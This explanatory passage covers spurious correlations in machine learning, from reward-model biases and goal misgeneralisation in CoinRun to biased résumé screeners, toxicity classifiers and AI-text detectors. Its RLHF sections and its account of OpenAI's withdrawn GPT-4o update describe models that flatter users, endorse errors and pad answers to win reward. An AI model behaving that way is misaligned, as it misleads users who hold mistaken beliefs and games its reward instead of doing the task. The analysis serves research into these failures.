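More spurious data often lowered accuracy, but not always. The clearest drop came when every good answer in the spurious examples was "no answer", so the model saw few real answers when 90% of the data was spurious. On other questions about documents, SFT often scored about 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for DPO and KTO. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, where raising the share of spurious data from 10% to 90% made little difference or slightly increased accuracy. On two of the three instruction-following tasks, scores were very low at both levels, so these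 results are weak evidence about the effect of spurious data.

One reason for the difference on documents could be that DPO and KTO learn from what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If only the good answers contain a date, the date is an easy way to tell them apart. SFT trains only on the good answers, so the model can only learn to reproduce the date.

The mixed results don't show that fine-tuning is safe from spurious correlations. The experiment had no version with 0% spurious data, so it didn't measure how much harm the first 10% did. Accuracy may also miss a learned shortcut. A model that adds "1947" to every answer has clearly learned the pattern, but a judge may still mark its answers correct.

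### Predicting people without the instructions

In July 2025, Binz and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments. They reported that it could predict human behaviour across 160 tasks, often better than models psychologists had built for individual tasks, and presented it as a model of human cognition. Researchers at Zhejiang University have since argued that it may rely on patterns in the answers instead of understanding the tasks.

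Researchers tested Centaur on four tasks with altered prompts, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. When they removed the instructions but kept the description of the procedure and the participants' responses, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It still did so on two of the four when they also removed the procedure and left only the choices, such as the letter J.

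A third version replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. Centaur mostly did not follow the order and again outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. It did best with the original prompts, so the instructions had some effect on its predictions.

A person's earlier choices can explain much of this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur receives the full history of a session in its prompt. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model can predict 80% of their choices without any information about the task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, and calls it a model of behaviour without cognition.

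The order to choose J is a less convincing test. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, and the choices in its prompt came from people who had followed the original instructions. Ignoring the order was therefore the best way to predict their next choice. The tests without instructions are stronger evidence because they show that good predictions don't require understanding the task. A tendency to repeat choices isn't spurious if researchers only want to predict the same people in the same experiment. It becomes misleading when they take the predictions as evidence of how people think, or use the model for a new experiment in which people's habits change.

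## What happens when a system is trained to pursue something that only correlates with the goal?

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature makes mistakes on unusual inputs, and a second system trained to get high scores from it learns to produce such inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them, and developers use its "cow" score to train an image generator. Grass raises the score, so the generator learns to put grass in every picture, including those where the cow is badly drawn or missing. Grass was a fairly good sign of a cow in the original photographs, but it no longer indicates one in the generator's pictures, so the score becomes a less reliable measure of whether a picture shows a cow.

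### How comparisons become scores

Developers often train chat models this way because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a network, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

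Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the standard formula that links scores to choices. If two answers have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training sets the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, and any feature that is more common in the preferred answers can help. In WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would therefore score the longer one 0.23 points higher.

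The next step amplifies such preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual version of RLHF, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta R(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours the score over staying close to the old model.

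### An example with invented scores

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user. Each prompt states the user's belief, which is right 90% of the time, and the language model either agrees or disagrees. When the user is right, agreeing scores 2.5 points and disagreeing scores 0. When the user is wrong, agreeing scores 1.5 points and disagreeing scores 1. Before RLHF, the language model answers correctly 80% of the time, whether the user is right or wrong.

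| Pressure $\beta$ | Correct when user is right | Correct when user is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before RLHF) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 70.8% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 35.1% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 2.6% | 90.3% |

Overall accuracy rises and then falls, but it never drops below its starting level, even as the model becomes almost useless to users with a mistaken belief. Agreement also becomes a weaker sign that an answer is correct. Before training, 97% of the answers that agree with the user are correct. At a pressure of 10, 90% are, which is how often the users themselves are right.

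Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. To measure how often reward models score it higher than accuracy, Shapira and colleagues collected prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

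They then generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the scores favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the selected one more sycophantic. On the others, it made the selected one less sycophantic, so optimisation doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the people who compare the answers. If those people prefer agreement, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also reward agreement, no matter how many comparisons it learns from.

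### How a slight preference for length grew

Singhal and colleagues tracked answer length through the whole procedure, using Llama models with 7 billion weights and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT's labels came from people, Stack's from upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD's from an automatic procedure. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
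|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins when the reward was length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

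On WebGPT, a slight preference for longer answers became a strong correlation between length and reward in the reward model, and answers more than doubled in length. The reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most training pairs. Their confident predictions tended to favor the longer answer, even when this was wrong, which suggests that length was much easier to learn than quality.

Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

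The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence of a problem than they appear. The language models that judged the contests may themselves favour long answers. Rewarding length also changed the answers in ways other than length. On WebGPT, the model trained this way won 56% of its contests with answers averaging 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48%, with 141 tokens. Longer answers can also be more informative, so some preference for them is reasonable.

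### What newer reward models favour

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model scored an incorrect answer against a correct one, and the correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

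The models' accuracy at choosing a correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer began with an expression of uncertainty. Formatting and style matter too. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models score near chance on the hard, style-controlled part of a test called RM-Bench.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model got right without a hint. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

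| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. In nearly a quarter of cases, even the best of the five models followed a wrong suggestion over the answer it otherwise ranked first.

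### Can developers remove one preference at a time?

Fein and colleagues tried to remove individual preferences without retraining. For length, they recorded a reward model's internal signals for padded and concise answers and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the signals $h$ of every new answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

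Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Even 0.10 was far below the 2023 values, although the prompts and models differ. Accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is unsurprising, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

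Other methods have had some success. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate causal from spurious features, and the model's scores for maths answers hardly vary with length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests its method on data deliberately contaminated with sycophantic phrases. In these tests, a standard reward model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples.

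Shapira and colleagues suggest replacing human judgements with explicit rules or oversight by other models, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model made the comparisons under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the reward model trained on them still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The reward model had a separate weight for each named behaviour, so the researchers could find the one for sycophancy and penalise it. Ratings then depended much less on whether users said they liked the content.

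Removing one preference may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open factual questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They argue that once the model could no longer gain points through length, training favoured confidence instead. Their explanation fits the low scores for hedged answers, but the penalty may also have discouraged hedging directly, because a hedge takes extra tokens.

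Correcting a reward model's preference for a feature that only correlates with the goal may replace it with a preference for another such feature. A review of 30 published attempts at such corrections found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out. Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers isn't enough, because the new preference may show up only in the answers of a model trained with that reward model.

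### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

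OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

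The term "spurious correlation" describes only part of this. Users often give a thumbs-up to good answers, but they may also give one to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings can favour agreement over quality. However, the ratings may have accurately reflected what users liked at the time. In that case, no network substituted one feature for another, and the error was giving too much weight to users' immediate approval. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account doesn't include results without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

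Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they share any misconception in the prompt. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, but the conjecture is untested.

The checks before release had a similar weakness, because OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings. Like a test set from the same collection as the training data, this trial could easily miss the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines already included an instruction that the model not be sycophantic.

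### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

A system can learn to pursue the wrong thing even when its reward is correct. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent, a network that chooses the character's moves, on 100,000 such levels. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities but behaves as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct, so the agent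 scored poorly when it missed the coin, unlike a sycophantic chat model, which earns a high score from a flawed reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's 3.6-point advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for coins.

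The coin had always been beside the end wall in training, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "head for the wall". But the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

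Whether the agent made a mistake is debatable. In every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the right-hand end, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which one the developers wanted. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the goal was underspecified. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point, and their method supports it. The method used unrewarded play in the new levels to produce two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. The method is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

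Given this objection, CoinRun shows only which of two equally rewarded goals this network learned. It isn't evidence that an agent will learn the wrong goal when its training clearly distinguishes that goal from the right one. But developers of more complex systems can't include in training every situation that would distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less open to the objection. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and made keys scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. It had never been rewarded for collecting keys, but collecting as many as possible had been a good strategy while they were scarce.

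In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This is somewhat surprising, because an agent that still ignored the coin but collected it by accident in 55.5% of those levels, as the crude program did, would miss only 0.9% of all the coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that goal misgeneralisation can arise because pursuing the wrong goal is almost optimal on average when the situations that expose it are rare. It proposes choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. In CoinRun, 2% may have been enough partly because it amounts to about 2,000 levels, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land.

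Agents need more varied training in some tasks than in others to learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner where the reward usually was until they spread the reward over a fairly large area. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for ways to predict such differences from how an agent was trained. It tests agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

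## How have such correlations affected decisions about people?

Employers use learned models to screen job applicants, online platforms use them to detect abusive comments, and universities use them to flag suspicious essays. When such a model treats one group worse than another, people tend to blame "biased data", a phrase that can refer to three different faults.

A spurious feature is a cue that goes with correct labels only in the data collected, as water goes with waterbirds. Prejudiced labels come from people who judged one group more harshly, so a model that reproduces every label also reproduces their judgement. When data is scarce, the labels are right and no cue has to be misleading, but the model has had too few examples from a group to tell that group's good cases from its bad ones.

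Adding more examples of an underrepresented group can fix a shortage of data and often weaken a spurious correlation. It doesn't correct prejudice in the labels if the same people label the new examples in the same way. Prejudiced labels also make the usual tests unreliable, because a model that reproduces the prejudice matches the labels and scores well, even on worst-group accuracy.

### Amazon's résumé screener

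In 2014, a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) bases its account on five people familiar with the project. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

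By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

The male majority among past applicants, which Dastin gives as the cause, isn't enough to explain this. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" then has no correlation with being hired, so penalising it wouldn't help a model predict hiring. A penalty could arise if the company had hired women at a lower rate, or if the models rewarded any resemblance to past résumés. The American Civil Liberties Union favours the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing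 that a system looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

The news report doesn't include the outcome the models learned to predict, so we can't tell whether prejudiced labels were involved. It does suggest that the models used a spurious feature, since captaining a women's chess club isn't evidence that someone is a worse programmer. Scarce data alone would probably have made the ratings of women erratic rather than consistently low.

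Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides their gender bias, the models had recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates" but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is not known whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool.

### Why deleting gender is not enough

Before giving up, Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. Researchers use the term "proxy" for a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, such as gender or race.

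Suppose 500 men and 500 women with equal qualifications apply for a job, and recruiters accept 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The verb "executed" appears on 80% of the men's résumés and 20% of the women's, but it doesn't reflect ability or influence the recruiters. A developer deletes gender from the data and trains a model to predict the recruiters' decisions.

| Résumé | Men | Women | Accepted by the recruiters |
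|---|---|---|---|
| With "executed" | 400 | 100 | 240 + 40 = 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Without it | 100 | 400 | 60 + 160 = 220 of 500 (44%) |

The verb now predicts acceptance. If the model shortlists the 500 applicants with the highest scores, it picks everyone who used the verb, 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The recruiters' 20-point gap grows to 60 points because ranking turns a small difference in scores into an all-or-nothing choice. With gender left in, the model would have picked all the men and no women, so deleting it helped, but the gap is still wider than the recruiters' own.

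Deleting the verb as well would work only if nothing else on the résumé indicated gender. A majority vote of three independent cues as strong as the verb would correctly identify the gender of 90% of applicants, and Amazon's models could draw on tens of thousands of terms. The same problem arises with medical images, from which a network can recognise a patient's race even though nobody entered it.

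In this example, the verb is a spurious feature that affects the model's predictions only because the labels reflect prejudice. If the labels had reflected ability instead, the share of successes would have been the same in both rows, and the verb would not have helped the model predict success.

### A bookshelf in the background

Some employers assess applicants by video. In 2021, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested software from Retorio, a Munich startup, that rates personality from video. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that a bookshelf in the background improved the ratings and that wearing glasses could also change them.

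Neither is a sound basis for judging personality, so the test suggests that the software relied on a spurious feature. The test doesn't show how the software learned to do this. It could have learned from mistaken labels, if people rated the training videos and were impressed by books, or from correct labels, if the more conscientious people in the videos happened to own more bookshelves. The journalists tested the software themselves, so their result doesn't show what happened to real applicants.

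### Language models as recruiters

Auditors now test general language models as recruiters, using a method from studies in which human employers received identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses names to signal gender.

The direction of bias in language models' hiring decisions has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on paired applications, with more than 24,000 job postings per model. Among OpenAI's models, White applicants had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points in 2023, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.61 points in 2024, and there was no gap in 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither gender. A two-point gap means about 20 more favourable decisions per 1,000 applications, and the total grows if many employers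 use the same model.

Old prejudices in the pretraining text can't easily explain a reversal within a year or so. Developers may have overcorrected during later training, but the audit measured only the models' decisions, not their causes.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found larger effects in six models by varying the job advertisement's wording. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty. The effect was 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Wording that subtly signals exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more, with effects of 0.646 to 0.758.

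The effect in that experiment came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group, so deleting the label should help, but a real résumé has names, colleges and clubs that could also indicate the group. Both audits show that the models used demographic signals, but not whether they learned to do so from prejudiced judgements in their training text or from associations that were accurate there but irrelevant to the candidate.

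### Identity words and dialect in content moderation

Online platforms use classifiers to find toxic comments. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two problems with these classifiers that look similar but have different causes.

Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that words for identities can become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training comments. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 training comments that contain "gay" are abusive, compared with 10% of all other comments. A classifier can lower its error by treating the word as a sign of abuse, and may then flag "I am a gay man". This can happen even if every training comment is labeled correctly, because the word is a spurious feature. Adding 5,000 harmless comments with the word would bring its abusive share down to 10% and remove the correlation. Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring the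 problem with artificial test sentences, which can be identical except for the identity word.

The problem persisted in later research models, including those that Puli and colleagues trained on CivilComments in 2023.

Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

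A higher rate of flagged tweets doesn't prove an error, because the tweets themselves might differ. But in an experiment, Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. The wording was the same, so at least some of the original labels reflected the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

Annotators' racial prejudice also seems to affect the labels. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Having the same annotators label more tweets would only make the correlation between dialect and toxicity labels more precise, much as more data did for the skewed words in Gardner and colleagues' model of a biased collector. Better-informed annotators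 could reduce the correlation.

All of these studies tested research classifiers or annotators, so they don't establish how often today's platforms wrongly remove posts by Black users.

### Detectors of AI-written text

A text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Many detectors use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, each based on the tokens before it, then

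$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to write predictably, but people with a limited vocabulary also write this way.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning that a language model could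 predict their words more easily.

The two groups of writers differ in age and task as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also changed the essays' vocabulary. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the share flagged as machine-written fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is ambiguous because the simplified essays did contain machine-written wording. The first is good evidence that the detectors relied on vocabulary, because they flagged fewer essays even though a machine had edited them.

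Companies that sell detectors dispute that the bias persists. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports that the company's detector flagged none of the TOEFL essays and 0.09% of another 5,600 essays by Asian university students. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reported a significant gap only for texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

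Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Different Time, Different Language* when they independently tested Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, on the essays from 2023.

| Detector | TOEFL essays flagged | American essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors from 2023, average | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| GPTZero, updated version (tested by Pangram) | 7.7% | – |
| Pangram (its own test) | 0% | – |
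| Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |

Plagramme's scores were almost uncorrelated with perplexity on these essays, so perplexity did not explain its mistakes. Some current detectors also do worse than Pangram says its own does. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often. *BAID* (2025) also found disparities for dialectal and informal English.

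The pattern also depends on the language. Al Ali and colleagues found that learners of Czech wrote less predictable essays than native speakers did, probably because the learners' mistakes in Czech's complicated word endings outweighed the effect of their limited vocabulary. Across three types of detector, they found no consistent bias against learners. One detector they trained had seemed biased, wrongly flagging 48% of learners' essays and 28% of native children's. But the native children's files contained non-breaking spaces, a rare character that keeps two words on the same line. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the share of native essays flagged rose to 58%. The detector had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of a human writer, so the native children's advantage came from an accident of formatting.

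### Same author, different style

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open AI-text detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each in versions from before and after professional editing. This allowed comparisons between versions of the same text rather than between different writers. For documents from before ChatGPT, the detectors flagged between 0% and 100% of the unedited versions as AI-written.

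Editing lowered that share from 16.7% to 7.6% for a detector called MAGE but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. The author and content stayed the same, so these detectors responded to style. Making English sound more native doesn't always make a detector more likely to classify it as human-written.

The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of its researchers works for the editing company. It also used the same cutoff of 0.5 for every detector, so a rate of 100% may show only that the cutoff didn't suit the detector. The settings users choose can also affect the false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for GPTZero on individual essays from before ChatGPT, but the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use.

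The TOEFL essays are known to be written by people, so prejudiced labels don't explain the errors on them. The vocabulary experiment suggests that detectors rely on a spurious feature, which some may have learned because of scarce data. If a training set contains few essays by English learners, plain wording can be a reliable sign of machine-written text in that set. Pangram attributes its low error rate to the composition of its training set, which fits this explanation, but Pangram sells the detector. Scarce data can't fully explain the errors of detectors that simply apply a cutoff to perplexity, because their developers chose that cue.

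### What happened to students

Universities have used these scores in misconduct cases. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales, describes one in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Turnitin had indicated that an international student's assignment contained a high percentage of AI-generated text. A panel found the student guilty of using AI and colluding with another person, and lowered the student's overall degree mark by 10%.

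The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint. It accepted the finding of collusion but said that the university had not shown what evidence of AI use had convinced the panel. The panel had also recorded that the student admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, when the student had described looking up synonyms on Google. And the university had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the allegations. The case shows how a doubtful score can lead to a penalty without anyone checking it, though it doesn't establish that the detector was wrong about this assignment.

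*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another of the ombudsman's cases, in which detection software twice flagged work by a student with autism who had not used AI. The university penalised the student the second time, then reversed its decision. Aformeziem also reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and that Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026.

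## How can one find out what a model relies on?

A high test score doesn't show which features a network used, and nobody can identify them by looking at its millions of weights. Developers have to run separate checks, and which ones they can run depends on what they already know. They may have a record of which group each test example belongs to, suspect a particular feature, have only a list of candidates, or have no idea what to look for.

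### Comparing groups and hospitals

Measuring accuracy separately for each group requires only a record of which group each example belongs to. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier from two collections of chest X-rays, as developers might have done early in the pandemic. One held 2,597 older images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all of people without COVID-19. The other was a public collection on GitHub, with 535 images of people with and without the disease.

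The classifier's accuracies on infected and uninfected people averaged 88.6%. When the researchers split the results by source, they found that it had classified every NIH image correctly but had wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected people in the GitHub collection as infected. The two accuracies averaged 75.2% on that collection, which implies that the classifier caught about 90% of the infections there.

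Pathak and colleagues note that such comparisons need enough examples from each group. If a model is correct for 80% of a group, a test on 25 of its members can easily give anything from 64% to 96% by chance. With 400 members, the range narrows to 76–84%. As with the pathology models, finding a gap between groups doesn't reveal its cause.

Testing a model at a hospital that contributed no training data can expose a failure nobody anticipated, although a drop in accuracy there has several possible causes. Steady accuracy doesn't prove the model is safe either. Doctors in many hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that detects drains instead of the collapsed lung itself could do well at all of them.

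### Changing one feature

Developers who suspect that a model relies on a particular feature can add it to an input without changing anything else and see whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added the feature to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the class associated with the feature. The score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to that class. They counted a model as relying on the feature if the score was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score was below 0.1.

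In an invented example, developers suspect that a skin-cancer network relies on rulers. They collect 1,000 photographs of harmless lesions without a ruler, and the network classifies 900 of them as benign. They make two copies of each of these 900 photographs. They paste a ruler beside the lesion in one copy and, as a control, a blank strip of the same size in the same place in the other.

| Edit | Answer changes to "malignant" | Answer stays "benign" |
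|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 270 | 630 |
| Blank strip | 45 | 855 |

The score for the ruler is 270/900 = 0.30, but pasting anything into a photograph changes some answers. At most 45 of those 270 answers also changed with the strip, so at least 225 (25% of the 900) changed with the ruler but not with the strip. The developers can conclude that this network's output depends on the pasted ruler, and that the ruler is enough to change the diagnosis in at least a quarter of these photographs.

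The result doesn't show that the network ignores the lesion, since 630 answers stayed the same. The 25% also isn't an estimate of the error rate in a clinic. If staff there use a ruler for only a tenth of harmless lesions, rulers would cause roughly two or three extra false alarms per 100 harmless lesions. A real ruler might also have a different effect from a pasted one.

A score of zero wouldn't have shown that the network ignores rulers, because a ruler could raise the estimated risk of cancer from 10% to 40% in every photograph and still leave it below the 50% at which the final answer changes. Recording the network's estimates as well as its final answers would reveal this effect.

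*AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a method for testing whether a diagnosis depends on a patient's sex or race, which can't simply be pasted into an image. A generative model redraws the medical image as if the patient had a different demographic attribute. It should keep the anatomy and signs of disease the same, so that a change in the diagnosis points to bias. This conclusion depends on how well the generator changes the attribute alone. If it also changes the size of the heart when it changes the sex, the diagnosis may change for a legitimate reason.

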